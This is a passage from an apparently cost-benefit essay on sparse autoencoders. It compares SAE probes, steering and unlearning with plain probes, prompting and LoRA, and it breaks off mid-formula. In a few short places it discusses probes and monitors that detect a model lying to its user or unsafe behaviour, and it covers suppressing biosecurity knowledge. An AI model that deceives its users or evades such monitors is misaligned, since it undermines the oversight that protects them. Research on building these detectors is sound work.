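Max-pooling also makes the comparison easier for SAEs. A latent's highest value can show that a concept appeared somewhere in the text, but the highest value of a raw activation entry means little, because a single entry seldom has a clear meaning. A fairer plain probe learns which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two learned vectors, q and v:

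score = Σ softmax(q·xₜ) × (v·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation of token t. The product v·xₜ scores the token, and the softmax turns the values of q·xₜ into weights that add up to 1. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe has only 7,168 parameters.

On a sample of the team's datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the plain baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the team added the attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both methods. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

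Tillman and Mossing likewise found that max-pooled SAE probes on GPT-4o generally beat plain last-token probes, but they did not test an attention probe. In two of their four tests on unfamiliar data, SAE probes generalised worse than plain ones. The SAE probes did especially badly when trained on English and tested on other languages, which is where Anthropic's SAE classifier had its largest advantage.

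A third method in the study is to prompt the model with a question about the passage, then fit a plain probe to the resulting activations. This prompted probe needed the fewest labels, and with plenty of labels it did about as well as the SAE probe. Combining the two helped little. The SAE's main advantage over the prompted probe is that it doesn't require running the model on the passage again, but an attention probe doesn't either.

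Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare Kantamneni's results with a study of Gemma models by Gallifant and colleagues that favoured sparse autoencoders. Both studies tried pooling, but Gallifant's used last-token baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters, but that nobody can say how much of the disagreement it explains without matching the model, data, latents and classifier.

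### Personal information at Rakuten

The best evidence for SAE probes in a real product comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, the detector had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones.

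Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on its activations at layer 12. It then trained classifiers to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal information or as none. Rakuten chose the SAE version for its product. Whether the SAE was worth training depends on the method it is compared with.

| Alternative | Quality of the SAE probe | Running cost of the SAE probe |
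|---|---|---|
| Prompting GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 | Comparable | 10 to 500 times lower |
| Plain and attention probes on Llama | Higher recall, especially on real messages | About the same |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model | Equal recall on exact matches, lower on partial matches | Probably higher, because Llama is much larger |

Goodfire notes that the saving of 10 to 500 times applies to plain probes as well. It comes from classifying a small model's activations instead of asking a large model to write an answer, so it doesn't help justify the cost of training the SAE. Neither does most of the improvement over Llama's own answers. Llama reached an F1 score of 51% when asked to find the personal information, compared with 96% for the SAE probe.

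The SAE's own contribution was better recall, the share of personal information that the detector catches. Plain probes lost much more recall than SAE probes on moving from synthetic to real messages. Attention probes held up better than other plain probes but still did worse than SAE probes, even after the team tried many settings.

The upfront cost of this SAE was probably modest. If it was trained on 8 billion tokens, as in the worked example, collecting the activations and training would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or $130 of GPU time. The classifier does not need descriptions of the latents, so with two weeks of an engineer's time, the total comes to about $8,100. Rakuten has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, so a few more percentage points of recall could easily be worth that much. If plain probes were the only alternative, one deployment could recoup the cost of the SAE.

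The fine-tuned DeBERTa model weakens that case, because it matched or beat the SAE probe on recall and is much smaller than Llama. Goodfire acknowledges this but replies that a company with many detectors would have to retrain DeBERTa for each new category or run several copies, whereas it can add probes to a shared Llama with almost no extra compute. That is a good reason to use probes, but it applies equally to plain probes. Additional detectors would help justify training the SAE only if its recall advantage recurred on later tasks, and Goodfire reports results for only one task.

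Some evidence suggests that the SAE might not earn back its training cost. On English-only data from the training distribution, SAE probes did not beat plain probes. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, including the Japanese text, the large shift from synthetic to real messages, the smaller dictionary and the need to classify individual tokens. If those conditions matter, the SAE would help with fewer of a company's tasks. The notes to a podcast with two of Goodfire's staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, also list detecting personal information among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

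### Do SAEs reduce the need for labels?

An SAE could still repay its cost without improving scores if it let developers use fewer labels. In the worked example, the SAE saved $225 per task, on the assumption that an SAE probe with 100 labels matches a plain probe with 1,000.

The scarce-data results from Kantamneni and colleagues test that assumption. If an SAE probe with 100 labels matched a plain probe with 1,000, it should beat a plain probe with 100, unless the extra 900 labels made no difference, in which case the plain probe would need only 100 too. The team found no average advantage for SAEs at any training-set size from 2 to 1,024 examples. The expected saving on labels for typical tasks is therefore close to zero, not $225.

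Some of the hardest cases involve rare behaviour, such as a model lying to its user, where a developer may have thousands of normal examples but only a few of the behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, with as few as one positive example. It found two ways to get more out of those examples, both of which need few resources and no SAE.

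The simpler way to improve probes when positive examples are scarce is to keep all the normal examples instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes. With 1 to 10 positive examples, this raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on a test of honesty. The benefit did not clearly carry over to a different spam dataset. The other way is to have a language model write more positive examples. Doubling their number with GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding far more synthetic examples made most probes worse, but SAE probes kept improving even at 10 or 20 times the original number.

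These methods make it harder for an SAE to repay its cost. If an engineer needs two hours, or $200, to find and verify each real example of a rare behaviour, a tool that makes ten examples as useful as twenty saves $2,000 per task. An SAE that did this would break even after five tasks. But a language model can write ten short texts for well under a dollar, so the SAE has to offer something those texts don't. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept, and that a model may write poor examples of behaviour it barely understands.

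SAEs look better when there are no positive examples to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. For one such detector, using SAE latents instead of raw activations raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. If each 0.01 of AUC is worth $500, that gain of 0.114 would cover the SAE's training cost after two tasks.

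That calculation leaves out other methods that need no labels. A developer who can describe the danger can ask a language model to look for it, as Tillman and Mossing suggest. An AUC of 0.806 is low for a safety monitor, so a developer who can find even a few unsafe examples should test a plain probe too. The SAE's advantage is most secure when the developer has neither examples nor a description of the danger.

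### Do SAEs expose flawed datasets?

SAEs can also help researchers find spurious correlations in a dataset. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent strongly pushed their classifier towards labelling a prompt harmless. The latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which happened to be more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. The team wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the plain one then labelled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. Endings the team designed by inspecting raw activations were far less effective.

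The latent had therefore revealed a weakness in the plain classifier as well, and a developer could fix both by correcting the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, then checked whether a plain probe could have found the same problems. One of their datasets is for classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A latent that separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, responded mostly to punctuation, and the team found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They then ran the plain probe on about 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also mostly on punctuation. That check costs about 5 cents of GPU time at the worked example's prices.

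A single latent's predictions contradicted many of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and were often right. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. A plain probe also pointed to the mislabelling, but the latent did much better on the mislabelled sentences than the probe, whose training data included the wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled sentences make up a quarter of the data, so a 15-point lead on them would imply a deficit of about 5 points on the rest.

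An SAE may still make such problems quicker to find. It separates the patterns in a dataset into many latents, often with descriptions already written, while a plain probe combines them into one direction. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks in their own dataset using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. If an SAE saves an engineer half a day per dataset, worth $400, the savings cover its $9,050 cost after 23 datasets.

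But a company can get this benefit without an SAE for its own model. As Smith and colleagues point out, the flaws are in the text, so a developer can look for them with a public SAE for Gemma 2 and then train the detector on a different model. The company saves the same half-day without spending the $9,050. Dataset checks are therefore a good reason to download an SAE, but they seldom justify training one unless the company's data is so specialised that public SAEs lack the relevant latents.

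## Do they earn it back in changing a model's behaviour?

The main alternative to an SAE for classification is a plain probe. For steering, the strongest alternative is prompting, which is also the easiest to set up because a developer only has to ask the model for the behaviour. To justify its $9,050 cost, an SAE has to steer better than the alternatives, need fewer labels, or save enough of the tokens that a prompt adds to every call.

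### How a latent changes the output

Each latent f has a direction in the decoder, d_f. A developer can add a multiple of it to the activation x, as with any steering vector, or clamp the latent, which means holding it at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp by running the SAE, replacing the latent's value z_f with α, decoding the result and adding back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Most of this cancels:

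x′ = (Dz′ + c) + (x − Dz − c) = x + (α − z_f) d_f

So clamping also adds a multiple of d_f that depends on how active the latent already was. With a JumpReLU SAE, the developer needs only one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder. In a typical use, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, found latents that mediate refusal, and clamped them to high values so that the model refused more unsafe requests.

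Among the alternatives to sparse autoencoders, a prompt needs only a description of the behaviour, while a difference-of-means vector and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) need examples. A developer can merge LoRA's update into the model's weights so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

### A benchmark with 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts taken from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any criterion scores zero. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to test it.

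| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction per concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

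With these scores, the quality term in the break-even formula is negative against every competing method, including the difference of means, which needs no training. The test also favoured the SAE, because every concept came from the description of one of its latents. In practice, a company's concept might have no latent.

Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1 at $0.008 per concept. At that rate, directions for 131,072 concepts, one for each latent in the worked example, would cost about $1,050. The example SAE costs the same in GPU time and descriptions. But few companies want to steer that many behaviours, and directions for 20 would cost 16 cents. These figures leave out staff time.

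### Choosing better latents

The latents chosen with labels did no better than those chosen by description, which suggests that a latent can be good at detecting a concept and bad at producing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, for example, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strongly amplified a Gemma 2 latent that responds to the word "primary". The model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another latent by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

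They propose an output score to find latents of the second kind. It starts from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. The model then reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the latent amplified, and the score uses whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token:

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. It requires no labels.

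| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. However, at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest their rerun may have sampled different instructions, or that a language-model judge's scores are unstable. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the gain.

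The filtered averages also cover only the latents that passed, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. In a random sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. A developer whose concept belongs to a rejected latent has to use another method. The paper's claim that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20 matches a comparison with LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher, and SAEs reach 87% of its score. At layer 31, the filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered latents at both layers.

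Scoring one latent takes about six seconds on an A40 GPU, so scoring 20 candidates takes two minutes and costs 10 cents at the worked example's $3 an hour. Scoring all 131,072 latents would take 218 hours and cost about $655. The steering strength also has to be tuned, as it does for trained vectors. The judge's ratings for this cost $65 in total, or 6.5 cents per concept if that covers all 1,000 pairs of concept and latent.

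Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels to choose latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", keeping the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. But prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the tags are simpler than the original descriptions. LoRA's score comes from the old concepts, and it might have been higher on the new ones too.

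The two studies disagree about what makes a latent good for steering. Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to how well it steers. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, got most of their improvement from that information, and adding the output score helped only modestly. One possible explanation is that keeping 50 clear matches removes the difficult concepts, whatever the selection rule. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in production.

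More recent SAE methods tend to need the same data as task-specific methods. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks, and that steering works comparably well with latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe. A developer who chooses latents by their similarity to a probe has to train the probe first.

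*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a method that compares each latent's average value on texts that show a behaviour with its average on neutral texts, then builds a direction from the latents with the largest differences. This is closely related to the difference of means. If Δ is the vector of differences for all the latents, then the difference between the average reconstructions is

(Dz̄₊ + c) − (Dz̄₋ + c) = DΔ

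For an SAE that reconstructs perfectly, DΔ equals the difference-of-means vector. Keeping only the top few latents filters that vector, which is meant to remove side effects. The method therefore needs as many labels as difference-of-means, and training the SAE is worthwhile only if the filtering is good enough.

Some SAEs are not reused at all. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers models that control robots, includes SAE steering as a baseline and trains a separate SAE for each task. K is therefore one, and the gains on each task have to justify training a whole SAE.

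### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known practical success of SAE steering came from a software company, Benchify, which wanted a language model to write fuzz tests. These tests feed a program many varied inputs to expose bugs. They were not supposed to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai et al., 2024) used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and steer it away, and reported that this beat classification and steering with directions from supervised probes.

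In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that the result, if it held up, was the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in the wild. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both. The instructions were so long that fixing one fault in the prompt tended to cause another. But Marks suspected that someone skilled at writing synthetic data could train a probe that beat the SAE, and he put the chance that the team had been unlucky with its probe data at about 30%. In reply to another suggestion, Pai said that repeating the instruction just before generation had not helped, though he called this very circumstantial evidence.

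Readers also asked about rejection sampling, in which a program checks the output for regular expressions and has the model try again when it finds one. If a share p of outputs contains one, and attempts are independent, the model needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is 25% more generation when p is 20% and ten times as much when p is 90%. The team had not tested rejection sampling. Checking line by line may not work either, because by the time the model writes the expression, it may have skipped setup that a different solution needs.

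Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma Scope for one model and trained their own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. According to their model card, the Llama SAEs took about nine hours to train on A100 GPUs, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. That is $27 at $3 an hour, so nearly all of the upfront cost of about $8,000 would be two weeks of an engineer's time. In the card, they also advise against using these SAEs for general purposes.

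If Marks is right that a week of careful data writing, worth $4,000, would produce an equally good probe, training the SAEs pays off after about two similar tasks. A developer who uses Gemma Scope saves the $4,000 on the first task. The case is weaker evidence for training a new SAE than it appears, partly because nobody had put the system into production when the team answered these questions.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

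Developers sometimes want a model to forget something it has learned, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. The usual methods, called unlearning, train the weights to make the model worse on chosen texts while preserving everything else. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE latents instead and leaves the weights unchanged. It picks latents that are much more active on the texts to forget than on ordinary text, then measures the share of tokens in each input that activate at least one of them. If the share exceeds a threshold, the system clamps those latents to a large negative value throughout the input, and otherwise it changes nothing.

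They set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia text would exceed it. On Gemma 2 2B, they tested biosecurity questions that the original model always answered correctly.

| Method | Biosecurity questions still correct | General knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|
| SAE guardrail | 29.6% | 99.3% |
| RMU, which trains the weights to disrupt activations | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Earlier SAE method without the threshold | 59.2% | 99.0% |

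Random guessing would give 25%. All three rows show the settings that removed the most biosecurity knowledge while keeping at least 99% of general knowledge, so the rival methods were tuned too. In a second test, on news articles, the guardrail cut a score for remembered facts from 29.5 to 0.4, while RMU cut it only to 26.6, though RMU removed more of the verbatim text. The rival methods in that test used a fixed learning rate, so better tuning might have improved their results.

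None of the six rival methods in the biosecurity test combines a plain probe with a refusal. This omission matters because much of the SAE method's success depends on deciding when to intervene. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the threshold and clamped the same latents regardless of context, large clamps still suppressed biosecurity knowledge but also damaged general knowledge. Deciding whether an input concerns biological weapons is a classification task, and plain probes usually match SAEs on such tasks.

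The case for the guardrail is stronger when a developer has no texts to learn from. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 latents by searching the latents' public descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", and the resulting guardrail still beat RMU. The best threshold was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, so a developer would still need some examples to set it.

The paper's claim to save compute rests on avoiding training. The guardrail needs one forward pass over the data to choose latents, whereas its rivals run backwards through the model many times. But the comparison leaves out the SAE, whose cost the authors describe as amortized across multiple applications. A rough calculation shows how many applications that takes. The SAE has 16,384 latents and reads the fourth of the model's 26 layers. If its training used 4 billion tokens, collecting activations took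 about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and training about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, or 5 × 10¹⁸ in all. Training the 2.6 billion weights for ten passes over 3.3 million tokens, the largest set in the news test, takes

6 × 2.6 billion × 3.3 million × 10 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

The SAE therefore breaks even on compute after about ten requests of that size, or 40 requests with 0.8 million tokens each. This is one of the few cases where an SAE quickly saves as much compute as its training used, because both the model and the dictionary are small. But each large request saves only about $1.07 of GPU time, so with two weeks of engineering included, the SAE would need about 7,500 requests to break even financially. A company would have to justify the SAE by its better unlearning, and test a probe first.

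### What a prompt costs on every call

Steering does have one clear advantage over prompting. A prompt takes almost nothing to set up, but the model has to read it every time. An example steering prompt from Wu and colleagues has 81 words, or about 110 tokens. For the 9.2-billion-parameter model in the worked example, that adds

2 × 9.2 billion × 110 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹² FLOPs

to each call, which costs $0.0000042 at the same GPU speed and price. Adding a steering vector takes only 3,584 additions per token, so it saves nearly all of that. The next table shows how many calls each kind of vector needs to repay its setup. It assumes that an engineer spends as long on the prompt as on the vector, and it leaves out tuning the strength, which every vector needs.

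| Source of the vector | Setup cost | Calls to break even | Time at a million calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE | $9,050 | 2.1 billion | About 6 years |
| Downloaded SAE, 20 candidates scored | $0.10 | 24,000 | 34 minutes |
| Difference of means, labels from annotators | $250 | 59 million | 2 months |
| Difference of means, labels from a language model | $1.50 | 360,000 | 9 hours |
| ReFT-r1 | $0.008 | 1,900 | 3 minutes |

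The 2.1 billion calls needed to offset a new SAE's training compute can be spread across all the behaviours it steers. Fewer calls are needed if steering replaces a longer prompt, about 79 million for one of 3,000 tokens. However, a serving system can store and reuse its computations for a fixed opening prompt, which removes most of the compute saved by omitting it. The saving also depends on how the SAE is run. Arad and colleagues replace the whole activation with the SAE's output, which takes a full pass through the encoder and decoder. In the worked example, this uses more compute than the 110-token prompt once a call exceeds about 1,100 tokens.

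Even with heavy traffic, small differences in quality can outweigh the saving. If a badly steered answer costs the company one cent, one extra failure in every 2,400 calls cancels the saving. Prompting's lead in the benchmark is far larger than that, so saving tokens is only a good reason to steer when the vector works about as well as the prompt.

Where it does, the developer still has to choose between an SAE and a vector made for the task. Both give a list of 3,584 numbers, and adding either one takes the same compute. If the SAE steers equally well and needs no labels, it saves about $250 per behaviour compared with paying annotators, and breaks even after 36 behaviours. If a language model can write the labels, the SAE saves only $1.50 per behaviour and breaks even after about 6,000.

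## Does reuse pay when the concepts are not known in advance?

Detection and steering start from a concept that somebody has already named. A researcher may instead have 100,000 political speeches and want to know how the two parties' speeches differ. The researcher can't label examples for a probe without knowing what it should detect, so the usual alternative to an SAE is to give the texts to a language model and prompt it for patterns.

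Fitting a probe takes seconds of GPU time, but a language model looking for unknown concepts has to read all the texts, and usually has to reread them for each new question. With N tokens of text, Q questions and a price of p per token, the reading costs Q × N × p. A researcher with an SAE can run the texts through it once, store which latents were active, and use the same record for every later question. An SAE is therefore more likely to recover its upfront cost when compared with a language model than when compared with probes.

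### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, sets out in full the distinction between acting on known concepts, where SAEs have done poorly, and discovering unknown ones. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a publisher knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines mentioning it attract more clicks.

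The poor results of SAEs against probes and prompting have been attributed to the information that an SAE's reconstruction loses and to how well language models follow prompts. But an SAE also gives researchers a list of other concepts to consider, which a probe or prompt for one concept doesn't. They can search this list for latents that predict an outcome or are active during a task.

One example is a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and further experiments confirmed it. A researcher would have had to suspect that the model planned ahead before training a probe for "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

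Their other main example is a method the same five researchers published earlier, so on that point they are assessing their own work.

Peng and colleagues also concede that once a researcher has put a concept into words, a language model can mark which texts contain it, and the SAE's activations are "no longer needed". They see this as an advantage, because checking the concept this way exposes an unreliable latent before it does any harm. But it also affects the cost comparison, because the SAE's only contribution is then the original suggestion. The SAE has added nothing if a language model or a topic model would have suggested the same concept.

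### A small SAE for each dataset

The earlier method is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed to find features of a text that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. It has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings.
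2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only the desired number of latents, usually 20.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times per latent, then keep the description that lets GPT-4o mini best predict the latent's activity on 200 texts.

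Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome. The method works only if the description predicts the outcome nearly as well as the latent does. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts on which the latent is active and texts on which it isn't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that do and don't match the description. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues proved that

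S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision is the share of texts matching the concept that also activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that also match the concept. Suppose S(Z) is 0.20, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept is absent from 95% of texts. Then δ is about 0.105, so S(Ẑ) is at least 0.095. A researcher can therefore search thousands of latents with arithmetic that takes little compute, and use a language model only for the 20 best.

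The tests used Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o mini then marked which held-out texts matched each hypothesis, and a regression on all 20 showed which had a statistically significant effect.

| Method | How it finds patterns | Significant, out of 60 | Time on Congress | Cost on Congress |
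|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE trained on embeddings | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Language model names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Groups embeddings into topics | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | Language model proposes patterns from labelled examples | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC were run on only 20,000 of the 114,000 speech excerpts to limit their cost. Running either on all 200,000 Yelp training reviews would have cost more than $500, compared with about $1 for HypotheSAEs.

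Some of the findings were also new. In a longer run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant after the team controlled for the partisan phrases an earlier study had identified.

None of this saving comes from reusing an SAE, because the team trained new ones for each dataset. The SAE for the speeches has 4,096 latents and about 12.6 million weights. Training it for the maximum of 200 passes over the training excerpts would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, roughly the same as one linear probe in the worked example. The dollar figures leave out GPU time, which adds little. A version that skips the check on descriptions took under eight minutes including SAE training, which is at most 40 cents at $3 an hour. The saving from the first analysis therefore covers the cost of training the SAE.

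The saving comes from giving the language model less to read. HypotheSAEs checks three descriptions for each of 20 latents on 200 texts, which takes 12,000 readings regardless of the dataset's size, while NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model check hypotheses against every training text. HypotheSAEs reuses only the embedding model, which OpenAI had already trained.

Other researchers have copied this approach of training a small SAE for one purpose. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a study of which training examples shape a language model's behaviour, trained an SAE with only 32 latents on its own data and had GPT-5 describe each latent. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) keeps the three steps but changes the regression to control for variables the researcher chooses.

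### The cost of checking a discovery

The $1.29 covers proposing the hypotheses but not testing them on held-out texts. The 12,000 readings used 7.2 million tokens, or about 600 each. Testing 20 hypotheses on 12,000 held-out excerpts takes 240,000 readings, or 144 million tokens at the same length. HypoGeniC's bill implies a price of about 15 cents per million tokens, so the test costs about $22, many times as much as generating the hypotheses.

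Every method needs this test. When its cost is included, HypoGeniC costs 1.4 times as much as HypotheSAEs on the speeches, instead of more than eight times as much. HypotheSAEs has a larger advantage in how many of its hypotheses prove significant. The total cost per significant finding is about $1.50 for HypotheSAEs, $2.20 for BERTopic, $6.50 for HypoGeniC and $11 for NLParam. BERTopic uses no SAE and its cost per finding is close to that of HypotheSAEs, but it produced only one significant finding on the headlines, compared with 15 for HypotheSAEs.

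Checking fewer candidates saves money but can miss discoveries. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a protein model, reports that judging only the stable latents cost $0.33 per discovery, compared with $1.69 for judging all 141. Dividing the total costs by those figures gives about 9 discoveries from the stable latents and 17 from the full set. The paper also describes a filter that needs no extra SAEs and would have selected 25 latents, yielding 14 discoveries. At the same average price per latent, this would cost about $5, or $0.36 per discovery.

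### One SAE for any text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of reuse because it uses one finished SAE for four kinds of analysis. The researchers ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B as a reader and max-pooled the SAE's latents. Goodfire had already trained the SAE on chatbot conversations and described 61,521 of its 65,536 latents.

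The text an SAE analyzes can come from any source, including another model. This removes the main limit on an SAE's useful life, because a company can replace its chatbot every few months and keep using the same SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly treats the SAE's original training on an outside corpus as the step that generated the hypotheses for social science research, so researchers only need to test those hypotheses on a new dataset.

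The first of the four tasks was finding differences between datasets. Jiang and colleagues compared how often each latent was active in each dataset, wrote new descriptions for the 200 latents with the largest differences, and had a language model summarise them in at most ten hypotheses. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 asked users for clarification more often than nine other models did. When they compared many models at once, the SAE's hypotheses passed a language model's check more often than those from two methods built on language models alone. The pass rates were similar in simpler comparisons.

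The method was also tested on datasets with known differences, with the latents scored from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the right answer. The SAE scored 0.75 on film genres and 0.80 on tones of voice. Asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones.

The second task was finding features that occur together unexpectedly. The team hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the patterns, while a language model found them in only some random orderings of the texts. On 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot, the SAE method found a link between certain maths prompts and the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answers, which the language model missed. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned this link and sometimes used the phrase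 in answers about code.

The third task was grouping texts by a chosen property. The SAE grouped solutions to maths problems by style of reasoning, while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject. The fourth task was searching for texts with a given property. For a query about a model stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about such failures, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. The team measured search quality by mean average precision, which is highest when all the relevant texts come first. Averaged over six datasets, it was 0.44 for the SAE, 0.42 for the strongest embedding method and 0.49 for the two combined.

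Searching starts from a property that somebody has named, so here SAEs succeeded on the known-concepts side of Peng's distinction, where they usually do badly. However, the test compared them only with other search methods, not with a probe trained on labelled examples.

SAEs that took less compute to train did worse. With a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the team recovered none of the hidden patterns, probably because the dictionary often lacked the relevant concepts. For example, none of its descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic. A 65,000-latent SAE for the same model recovered some of the patterns, but with much more noise.

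### How many analyses repay the SAE?

Jiang and colleagues report that finding differences with their language-model methods costs two to eight times as much as with the SAE. That range matches the ratio of tokens processed, which can differ from the ratio of dollars spent. The count includes the new descriptions but leaves out the SAE's training and the 61,521 descriptions that already existed.

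The comparison doesn't include Goodfire's actual spending, so the upfront cost here is an estimate. Suppose the SAE was trained on 1 billion tokens. It reads layer 50 of 80, so collecting the activations uses about 44 billion of the model's parameters and takes 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Training the SAE adds 0.6 × 10¹⁹. Together, these steps cost about $200 in GPU time at the worked example's rates. Adding $400 for descriptions and $8,000 for two weeks of an engineer's time gives an upfront cost, F, of about $8,600.

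Running new text through the reader as far as layer 50 costs about 18 cents per million tokens. Let r be this price, R the number of tokens the reader processes, p the price of a language-model token and ΔG the number of those tokens that the SAE saves. If each analysis uses new text and the two methods are equally good, then

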